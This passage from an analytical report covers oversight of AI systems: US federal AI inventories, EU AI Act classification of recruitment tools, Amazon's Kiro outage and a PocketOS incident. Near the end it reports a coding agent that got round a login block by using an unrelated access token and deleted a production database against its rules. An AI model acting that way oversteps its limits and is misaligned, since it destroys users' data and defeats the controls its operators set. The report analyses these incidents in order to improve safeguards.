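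A fourth explanation for some of these downgrades may be that the rule changed. According to Brookings, agencies in 2024 had to report details of uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, a wider test than "principal basis". Langevin notes that the 2024 memo also used "principal basis" in its definition of AI that affects rights. An official who applied the wider wording in 2024 and the narrower one in 2025 could honestly have given the same system two different labels.

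The relabelling at Health and Human Services deserves more suspicion. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the department labelled two of nearly 450 uses high-impact and removed the stricter classification from each of the few it had flagged the year before. One of the reclassified uses relies on software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to process border agency data about the parents or guardians of separated children. A mistake could affect whether a child is reunited with their family. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and the published information doesn't show whether the system changed or the department misclassified it.

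An agency can have a good reason for labelling few AI uses high-impact. NASA labels one of its 425 uses high-impact, and its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that most of its AI is still in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. The article also reports that agencies across the government first presumed 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Brookings counted 445 uses that agencies did label high-impact, about four for every one they excluded.

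### The dispute over "principal basis"

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objects that AI usually informs a person's decision, and it can be hard to tell how much the person relied on it. She thinks it is much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover tools that only help officials search case files. Agencies would then have to apply all seven practices to many harmless uses, or waive them so often that a waiver would mean little.

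The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, complained in a blog post that agencies were reading the high-impact standard too cautiously and that hiring takes 87 days on average. The post accompanied *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo of 27 August in which OPM's director, Scott Kupor, explained how to apply the standard to hiring.

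Under Kupor's guidance, AI that screens résumés or recommends rejecting applicants is typically not high-impact if an authorised official reviews the whole application, would reach the same result from the source documents and uses those documents to justify the decision. The use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's results without reading the underlying documents, even if the procedure includes a review, or if their written reasons for a rejection only repeat the AI's. These are OPM's views, and each agency still makes its own determination.

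In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can summarise and assess candidates, which obviously affects who gets the job, and still be exempt from the minimum practices. He also thought the memo repeated the reasoning many agencies had used in their inventories, that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision itself.

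Kupor's test, as written, is stricter than that reasoning, but its conditions take a lot of time to meet. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and it takes ten minutes to read an application properly. An official who reads them all needs about 67 hours. The AI can save some of that time by pointing to the relevant passages, but most of the saving comes from not reading the rest, and an official who does that no longer meets the conditions. An agency under pressure to hire faster could therefore file an accurate determination in September and be in breach of it by November.

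Kupor's model wording deals with this by telling agencies to revisit the determination if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as described. Agencies could test the review by planting false cases. The manufacturer's screening feature would fail without any test, because the recruiter never sees the applicants it rejects.

### The waiver at Los Alamos

Energy was one of the few agencies using a waiver, which covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. Energy wrote in its entry that the Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. But it also classed the tool as not high-impact, and such tools don't need a waiver. Energy may have followed the practices voluntarily and recorded the one it skipped, or it may have changed the label after granting the waiver. FedScoop's account doesn't show which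 happened.

Most agencies' inventories don't mention waivers. M-25-21 requires an agency to publish a summary of each waiver or state publicly that it has none, so an inventory that doesn't mention waivers shouldn't be taken to mean there are none. In the plans Langevin reviewed, the Department of Labor said it expected to grant no waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration hadn't disclosed whether they had any.

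Waivers may be rare because agencies have easier options. An agency that grants one has to name the practice it is skipping, give a reason and renew the decision every year. If it decides instead that the system isn't high-impact, none of the seven practices apply and no annual renewal is required. The public learns more about the remaining risk from a waiver than from that decision, so the agency with the most waivers isn't necessarily the worst.

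### Completed forms and working oversight

Veterans Affairs has 90 uses with nine fields each, which makes 810 answers. A completed field has some value because an inspector can later compare it with what staff do, but it doesn't show that a clinician who disagrees with the software has time to overrule it. Friedler also told FedScoop that the department's 2024 inventory explained its protections for veterans in more detail than its entries in the consolidated 2025 inventory. She accepted that the department might be taking the same care without publishing it, but the missing detail left her less confident.

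Incomplete forms are often more informative than complete ones, because an agency has little reason to invent a gap. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. If that system was operating without a waiver or a pilot exemption, M-25-21 required NASA to stop using it.

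The State Department's gap is more ambiguous. The inventory had no information about an appeal process for the department's two remaining high-impact uses, so readers can't tell whether there is no way to appeal or there is an older procedure that nobody entered in the form. M-25-21 requires an appeal process only where appropriate and allows agencies to rely on existing ones.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact AI uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about how agencies were reducing the risks. Its report, published on 15 April, used the consolidated inventory, so it may not include entries that agencies completed around the deadline.

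An inventory would be better evidence of oversight if it also recorded what reviewers did. Three more columns could give the number of outputs they changed, the number of appeals that succeeded and the date of the last test with planted errors. These figures can be misread, but they are harder to produce without doing the reviews and tests.

### What an audit found that the inventory did not show

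In April, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees loans to them, was one of the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses of AI. It had published its first inventory of AI uses only in March, after failing to publish one for any year from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's account of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The inventory listed seven uses, and officials told the GAO that none was close to full implementation.

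In January, however, the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to prevent fraud. In July the SBA (2026) announced that it was formalising the pilot and using the software to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud in pandemic relief programmes. On 28 September the agency's inspector general published an advisory on a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), that pilot was missing from the inventory, and the inspector general believed it was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

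The inspector general has the better argument. M-25-21 lists detecting fraud against government services as a presumed high-impact use, so the SBA would need to document why this case is different. A wrong flag can put an innocent borrower under investigation even if, as the SBA's managers might argue, it only tells an investigator where to look. That description could be right if investigators read each loan file and judge it for themselves. The exemption for pilots is hard to apply here because it requires a certificate from the Chief AI Officer and central tracking, and nobody had put this pilot in the inventory. The SBA also had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

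This case shows that "no high-impact uses" can mean that nobody has looked properly. It is only one case, at an agency with a poor reporting record, so it doesn't show how many uses other agencies have left out. Public inventories also leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any uses that other agencies can't disclose, as FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* explains. Some agencies don't give listed uses a permanent identifier, so a renamed system can look like one system retired and another added.

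In March 2026 the GAO found that OMB's guidance didn't clearly set out how agencies should evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). The SBA has accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, which include creating a process for collecting every AI use and improving how it identifies high-impact uses. The inspector general will close the recommendations only after the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

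## When EU law allows a system to be classed as not high-risk

The manufacturer wanted a legal check of its recruitment software before it put an approval gate on the screening feature, which compares each application with the job description, ranks the applicants and rejects those with the lowest scores. Under the EU's AI Act, adding a recruiter's approval would almost certainly leave the feature in the high-risk class, but removing the ranking could lower its class. US federal rules differ in that a thorough review can take a hiring tool out of the "high-impact" category.

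Article 6 of the Act contains the test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads that article and apply it to dozens of examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted the final version yet, so some of the examples below could change. It took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

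### Intended purpose and Annex III

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Or it may be intended for one of the uses that Annex III lists in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services. Point 4(a) of that annex covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

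The list in Annex III is exhaustive. It doesn't include paying suppliers or deleting old drawings, so the manufacturer's invoice and storage agents fall outside it, even though the manufacturer ranked both above the screening feature in its triage. A company that addresses only its legally high-risk systems could leave its most dangerous agents without adequate oversight.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify than the screening feature, which its vendor sells for screening applicants. The Commission would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising shows the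 assistant sorting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers name recruitment among their products' uses.

### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions. The Commission's draft contains examples of each that would fit a recruitment department:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It might check an applicant's bar membership number against the official register and pass any problem to a person.
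- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. It might point out contradictions in a finished report without changing the conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review. It might audit anonymised hiring records for signs of bias.
- It performs a preparatory task. It might put the contents of CVs into a database for recruiters to search.

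The Commission reads these conditions narrowly and allows no others, so a provider whose tool meets none of them can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the tool is harmless.

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting who would do a job well counts as profiling, but sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. The bias audit in the list would lose its exemption if it also assessed the recruiters' personal characteristics.

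Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies and don't need prior approval. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In 2026 the EU shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Under the amending law, national authorities can still ask for the written assessment (Council of the European Union, 2026).

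If the exemption holds, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. The manufacturer should look up the database entry, as the Commission encourages buyers to do. It should also ask the vendor for the assessment, because the entry shows only that the vendor claims an exemption.

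### One tool in five versions

The table applies these rules to the manufacturer's tool as its functions change.

| What the tool does | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs to one format and files them in a database that recruiters search | Not high-risk, once the provider has documented and registered the exemption | Prepares the material without assessing anyone |
| Ranks applicants by how well they fit the job | High-risk | Evaluates candidates, and profiles them |
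| Ranks applicants and rejects the lowest automatically | High-risk | Same purpose, with nobody checking |
| Ranks applicants, and a recruiter signs each rejection | High-risk | The signature doesn't change the purpose |
| Audits anonymised decisions after recruiters have made them | Not high-risk, once the provider has documented and registered the exemption | Looks for patterns without affecting the applicants |

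In its draft, the Commission calls the first version, the CV database, a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt on either ground. Its search function needs more care, because every search returns results in some order. Alphabetical order doesn't depend on an applicant's merit, but a database that puts the "best matches" at the top ranks applicants and belongs in the second row.

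Adding a column of scores to the database therefore triggers all the duties for high-risk systems. The class doesn't change when the company adds automatic rejection, although this does far more to reduce a rejected applicant's chance of a fair hearing. The class shows whether the duties apply, but it is too coarse to show how urgently the company should act.

### Why a signature doesn't lower the class

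The Commission states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a purpose falls under Annex III. In one of its examples, which is close to the manufacturer's tool, software scores applicants and names the top five, and recruiters can review or override the result. The software is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to the decision and could push women or people with disabilities down the list.

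The structure of the Act supports this reading. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight removed a system from the class, a provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer be subject to it and could then remove the oversight. The timing of classification also supports this reading, because the provider has to classify the tool before selling it, when it can't know whether a customer's recruiters will read every application or sign off on everything without reading it.

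The rule on profiling has no exception for rankings that barely affect a recruiter's decision, and a tool that predicts how well people would do a job evaluates them even if the recruiter ignores the result. Suppose 12 people apply, and the recruiter reads all the applications and makes her choice before she looks at the scores. A provider could argue that Article 6(3) covers this system, since it is meant for systems that don't materially influence a decision, and this one arguably doesn't. The Court of Justice might have some sympathy for that argument, because the draft's narrow reading doesn't bind it, but the provider would still have to overcome the rule on profiling.

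Human involvement can still help to show that the tool's task is minor. In another of the Commission's examples, a tool is exempt because a recruiter decides which duties and qualifications a job involves, and the software only turns them into a job description. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they help to determine who can get the job. Demoting a tool can therefore lower its legal class if a person takes over the evaluation, but adding a human to approve the tool's evaluation can't.

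### Agents that link several actions

A vendor might try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting the tool into modules. One module extracts data from CVs, a second checks professional licences, a third compares the data with the job description and a fourth invites people to interviews. Three of these might be exempt if assessed separately.

The Commission would assess them together if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person, and it explicitly applies this to AI agents that coordinate linked actions. The extraction module would lose its exemption because it feeds the comparison, but the same software would stay exempt if it filled a database for recruiters to search. A module could also remain exempt if it is separable and doesn't shape the output. Scheduling interviews with people a recruiter has already chosen would probably qualify.

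An inventory entry such as "extracts data from CVs" may therefore be accurate and still lead to the wrong classification. Someone needs to find out what the next system does with the data.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

What the reviewer does matters much more under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application will usually have such effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Anyone who relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person affected obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

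If a recruiter reads an application and decides for herself, the decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. The ranking tool she uses is still high-risk under the AI Act. If she approves the tool's output without reviewing it, her approval probably doesn't change the position under either law. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require more than a token review, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

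In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise people would have no way to find out how their score was calculated, because the lender typically can't explain it and the agency would not have to.

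The Court didn't say what share of scores a lender must follow before it counts as drawing strongly on them. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Suppose 400 people apply to the manufacturer, the tool recommends 340 rejections, and the recruiter confirms all of them after 30 seconds each. The company would struggle to show that she made the decisions. If she had read the applications and invited 25 of the 340 to an interview, the company would have a much stronger case. It should record her reasons as well as her decisions as evidence.

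SCHUFA calculated scores for other companies on its own account, but a recruitment vendor often processes applications on the employer's behalf, and the employer would then probably be responsible for the decision. In both cases, the court's reasoning makes it risky to treat a score as only advice when people nearly always follow it.

The GDPR also applies now, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Automatic rejection could already be unlawful, which gives the manufacturer a legal reason to switch it off at once.

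### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Under Article 14, the provider must build a high-risk system so that overseers can, as appropriate, override or stop it, understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. For the ranking tool, this could mean showing recruiters which parts of an application lowered its score and letting them open the lowest-ranked applications, which the manufacturer's current set-up hides.

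Article 26 would require the manufacturer, as the deployer, to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. The manufacturer would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together the two articles cover most of the tests of adequate oversight, but neither expressly mentions the reviewer's time, although "support" could reasonably include it. A company might still appear to comply if it named a trained recruiter with full authority to override the tool but gave her 340 rejections to check in an afternoon.

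Under Article 26, a deployer must also suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. This duty could apply to the manufacturer if an audit showed that the tool consistently ranked older applicants lower for no reason related to the job. Having a person sign off on the rankings while the tool continued to produce them wouldn't satisfy the duty.

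### How a deployer becomes a provider

The manufacturer is normally a deployer when it buys a tool. It takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a guide to the draft on the legal blog Data Protection Report, gives the example of a company that builds an agent to sift CVs.

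The provider's duties are much heavier and include managing risks throughout development, preparing detailed technical documentation, assessing whether the system conforms to the Act, affixing the CE mark and registering the system. According to Data Protection Report, the documentation is harder to put together after development has finished. An HR employee who connects a general-purpose assistant to the applicants' mailbox is unlikely to have started this documentation.

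Who becomes the provider may depend on the assistant's sales material. If its vendor clearly excludes recruitment, the manufacturer changes the purpose by using it to rank applicants and becomes the provider. If the vendor advertises it for recruitment, the manufacturer can argue that it did not change the purpose. That argument is weaker if the company has built a new agent around the assistant, because it may then have developed its own system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the manufacturer should save the vendor's instructions and advertising from the day it started using the product.

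Using the vendor's ordinary settings is less of a problem. Switching on automatic rejection doesn't change the system's purpose if the vendor offers it as an option and describes it in the instructions. But if the vendor tells customers to review every rejection and the manufacturer writes a script that rejects everyone below 60 points, the manufacturer breaches the instructions. It may also have substantially modified the system, depending on how far the script changes what the vendor assessed.

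When a customer takes over as provider, the original vendor generally has to cooperate and supply the information the customer needs to comply. That duty doesn't apply if the vendor had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The manufacturer could then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them. That would be a strong reason to pause its own agent and buy a product built for recruitment.

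### The new dates and systems already in service

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, including applicant ranking, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to an update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rest were still in development.

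Under Article 111(2), the Act's duties apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. Private employers have no final deadline, but the Commission notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Commission's draft gives the cut-off date as 2 August 2026, but it describes Article 111 as it stood before the amendment. The Council's text refers to systems on the market before the relevant provisions apply, which for applicant ranking suggests 2 December 2027. A company that plans to rely on the grace period should check the date in the amended article, especially if its tool came onto the market between those dates.

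The grace period covers a type and model of system rather than each copy. If a vendor lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Under this rule, the manufacturer could lawfully buy a ranking tool in 2029 that has never met those requirements, though this would be a poor way to improve oversight.

### Whether a new gate or model ends the grace period

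The Council's text is ambiguous about small changes. One sentence protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", while another requires full compliance only after a "significant change". A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan in its first conformity assessment and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements. This definition is hard to apply to a system from before the cut-off, which may never have had such an assessment.

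Adding human approval outside the software probably isn't a design change. The manufacturer could use the tool's existing functions to switch off automatic rejection and have a recruiter send every rejection. If the vendor instead built a queue that held each rejection until someone approved it, the design would change, but the change probably wouldn't be significant, since the tool would score the same people in the same way for the same purpose. An authority could object that the queue affects compliance with Article 14. But if improving oversight ended the grace period, companies would have a reason to leave unsupervised tools as they are, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's aims.

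Replacing the language model that scores applicants is much more likely to count. The new model may favour different people, so the change directly affects accuracy, robustness and bias. The original Act's recitals give a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A security patch that doesn't change the scores shouldn't count. Routine updates to the same model fall between these two cases. For those, the vendor's best evidence would be a test that runs the old and new versions on the same applications and compares the rankings.

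It also matters who replaces the model. If the vendor does, it has to bring the system into compliance, and the manufacturer acquires a deployer's duties on the same day, perhaps without noticing. The manufacturer's contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of any change of model. If the manufacturer replaces the model itself, it could lose the grace period and become the provider as well.

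Pausing the tool doesn't alter its design, so the manufacturer should be able to switch the same version back on without losing the grace period. During the pause, the manufacturer can find out whether the vendor plans to change the model and, if so, who would have to comply.

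## Amazon's Kiro outage: an agent with its operator's permissions

The manufacturer's storage agent was dangerous mainly because it had its engineer's administrator rights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, appears to have made a similar mistake in December 2025. Its engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system, and a service went down. Amazon blames the permissions of the engineer involved. An AWS employee who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the engineers for letting an agent work unsupervised.

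### What happened in December

The Financial Times published its account on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours.

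An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a program runs on. Cloud engineers usually describe it in code, so deleting a test environment and rebuilding it is often the quickest way to clear a fault. In production, the live version that customers use, the same fix takes the service offline until the new environment works. It's unclear exactly what the engineers asked Kiro to do, but the AWS employee said they had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which suggests the task was a repair.

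Amazon published a rebuttal within a day, attributing the interruption to a role, or set of permissions, that someone had misconfigured. The company said that only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, had gone down, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the region was one of two in mainland China.

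| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Engineers were using an AI tool when the service went down | Agreed, though Amazon calls the tool's involvement a coincidence |
| The engineer's permissions were too broad | Agreed; Amazon told the Financial Times they were "broader than expected" |
| The outage affected only Cost Explorer in one Chinese region | Amazon; the internal post-mortem reported by the Financial Times also concerned cost management features |
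| Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Unnamed sources; Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied it |
| The outage lasted 13 hours | Unnamed sources; Amazon calls it "brief" and gives no length |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | The Financial Times; Amazon's rebuttal doesn't dispute it |
| A second AWS outage involved an AI tool | Disputed; Amazon says this incident happened outside AWS |
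| The AI tool caused the December outage | Disputed |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement didn't address the most striking claim, the deletion. Amazon flatly denied the claim about a second AWS outage, so its silence about the deletion is some evidence that the deletion happened. The denial applied only to AWS, since a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other incident had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

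### How the approval step disappeared

Kiro should have needed two approvals to change the live system. By default, it asks its user before taking any action. AWS also normally requires a second person to approve such a change, according to the Financial Times.

Kiro's requests for approval go to the engineer who started the task, and users can configure which actions it may take. An engineer hunting for a fault may face dozens of requests to read a log or restart a process, so allowing some of them in advance is reasonable. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer in December had switched the requests off or had clicked "yes", but only one person was involved in either case.

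A colleague's approval is guaranteed only if the access system requires it. Suppose an engineer's changes to production normally need a colleague's approval. During an emergency, someone gives her role the right to make changes directly and forgets to withdraw it. Nothing goes wrong for months, because she still asks a colleague out of habit and would never delete a live environment to fix a small fault. Then she starts an agent that uses her login. The access system treats its commands as hers and carries them out, and nothing in the software makes the agent ask anyone else first.

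Amazon hasn't published this much detail, but the example fits what both sides report. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true of the permission, since an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but the agent may still have made a difference. Amazon says it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even at the same error rate, though, an agent that makes ten times as many changes as a person will cause ten times as many outages. The outage, as reported, required both an agent that tried to delete the environment and a role that allowed it, and the role is much easier to fix.

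To reveal the problem, an inventory entry for Kiro would have had to show whose login the agent used, what that login could do in production and whether a second person had to agree. An ordinary entry might have left these out, even if it accurately listed Kiro as a coding assistant that asks for approval by default and named the team that owned it and the engineer who reviewed its work.

As in the manufacturer's triage, these details have to come from the access settings, because the engineer's permissions were broader than Amazon expected. Kiro also needs more than one entry, because it can do little damage under a trainee's login but can shut down a service under an administrator's.

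### Peer review, narrower permissions and recovery

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. The new rule suggests that AWS had not enforced a second person's approval everywhere before. According to The Decoder, these changes are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. But companies often add controls after a human mistake, so the new rule doesn't prove that the agent was at fault.

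"Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague approves each change, or only that a colleague approves the engineer's access to the live system. Approving only the engineer's access would not stop an agent that uses the engineer's login from deleting the environment. A colleague who reviews each change would see the proposed deletion, but whether she stops it depends on how reliably people spot dangerous commands.

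Reviewers may also skip the review. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's shared record. SonarSource sells software that checks code, so it benefits from that finding. An unnamed Amazon engineer interviewed for *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also said that people rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing code. Amazon's managers had set a target of 80% weekly use for the company's AI coding tool, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Such a target can increase the number of changes without giving reviewers more time.

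The alternative is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. AWS could give Kiro its own login that can read production logs and change test environments but cannot delete anything in production. The cloud platform would then block any command to delete production resources, even if no one was paying attention. The logs would also show which actions came from the agent and which from the engineer.

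Narrow permissions take work to maintain because somebody has to find out what each task needs. Engineers who keep being denied access will also ask for broader permissions. Even narrow permissions can't prevent mistakes in work the agent is allowed to do. If Kiro is allowed to change how long a program waits for a reply, it can choose a value that brings the program down. A colleague who reviews the change might notice the mistake.

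AWS should therefore narrow the permissions first and use peer review for the dangerous changes that remain. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. If an agent can't delete a live environment, an engineer who needs to delete one can make a separate request. A reviewer who gets three such requests a week can read them far more carefully than one who gets 50 a day.

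Recovery matters because some harmful changes will get through anyway. Staff can rebuild the service from the code that describes its environment, if that code is complete, but they only know how long that takes if they have practised. If the 13-hour figure is right, AWS might have learned from a rehearsal that rebuilding Cost Explorer could take most of a day. Practice helps whether the next failure comes from an agent, an engineer or a broken disk, but customers still go without service during the rebuild.

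Pausing Kiro completely would have prevented it from using the misconfigured role, but the engineer and any other tool with the same login could still have used it. Amazon's argument is strong on this point. A company that doesn't yet know which of its roles are too broad could block its agents from production while it checks, and let them keep writing code in test environments. Once it has fixed the roles, it gains little from a complete pause.

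### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to a Financial Times report cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). These had far larger effects than the December outage. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* relays estimates of 120,000 lost orders on 2 March, when the checkout showed wrong delivery times, and 6.3 million on 5 March. The 5 March outage lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

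Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a series of incidents, along with new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide the cause or that the reference was a mistake.

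Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the 2 March outage, since NDTV reports that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible for it.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*) and said in its own post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

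However, NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review any code change, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated checks. The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial if these rules applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not engineers used AI. Changes made with AI would still have needed two reviewers.

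A rule based on the importance of the system makes more sense than one based on who or what wrote the code. The engineer who followed the bad advice might have typed the change himself and not thought of it as AI-assisted. According to the internal documents, the worst outage, on 5 March, came from a change that someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process. If that change involved no AI, senior sign-off for AI-assisted work would not have covered it. More reviewers wouldn't have helped either, unless the deployment software blocked changes that lacked their approval.

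The wiki incident also shows that demotion doesn't prevent every error, since the tool was already limited to giving advice and a person made the change. A reviewer who knew the current procedure might have objected, but one who looked it up on the same wiki would probably have agreed. Correcting the wiki helps everyone who reads it, including people who never use the AI tool. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

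Amazon says its systems allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Another safeguard, then, is to release changes to a small share of customers first. If the faulty change of 5 March had reached only 1% of shoppers, Amazon would have lost roughly 63,000 orders over the same six hours instead of 6.3 million. Staff might also have noticed the fault and withdrawn the change before it reached anyone else.

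### When an agent deletes a database

Cost Explorer was working again within a day, and neither Amazon nor the Financial Times's sources mentioned any lost data. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, nearly had a much worse outcome on 24 April 2026. Its founder described the incident in a post written before he knew whether he would recover his data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

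Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login. It searched for another way in and found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume holding the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

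Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without a request, but they did not restrict the token, which let the agent delete the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the guess is at least consistent with the task it was working on.

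Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could delete a database. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

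A token restricted to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS probably needed to manage the web addresses of its live site, and a token for the live project might still have been able to delete the live database. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, down to a single environment. Crane wanted tokens that also restrict which actions it can take, which would have let PocketOS manage web addresses with a token that couldn't delete the database.

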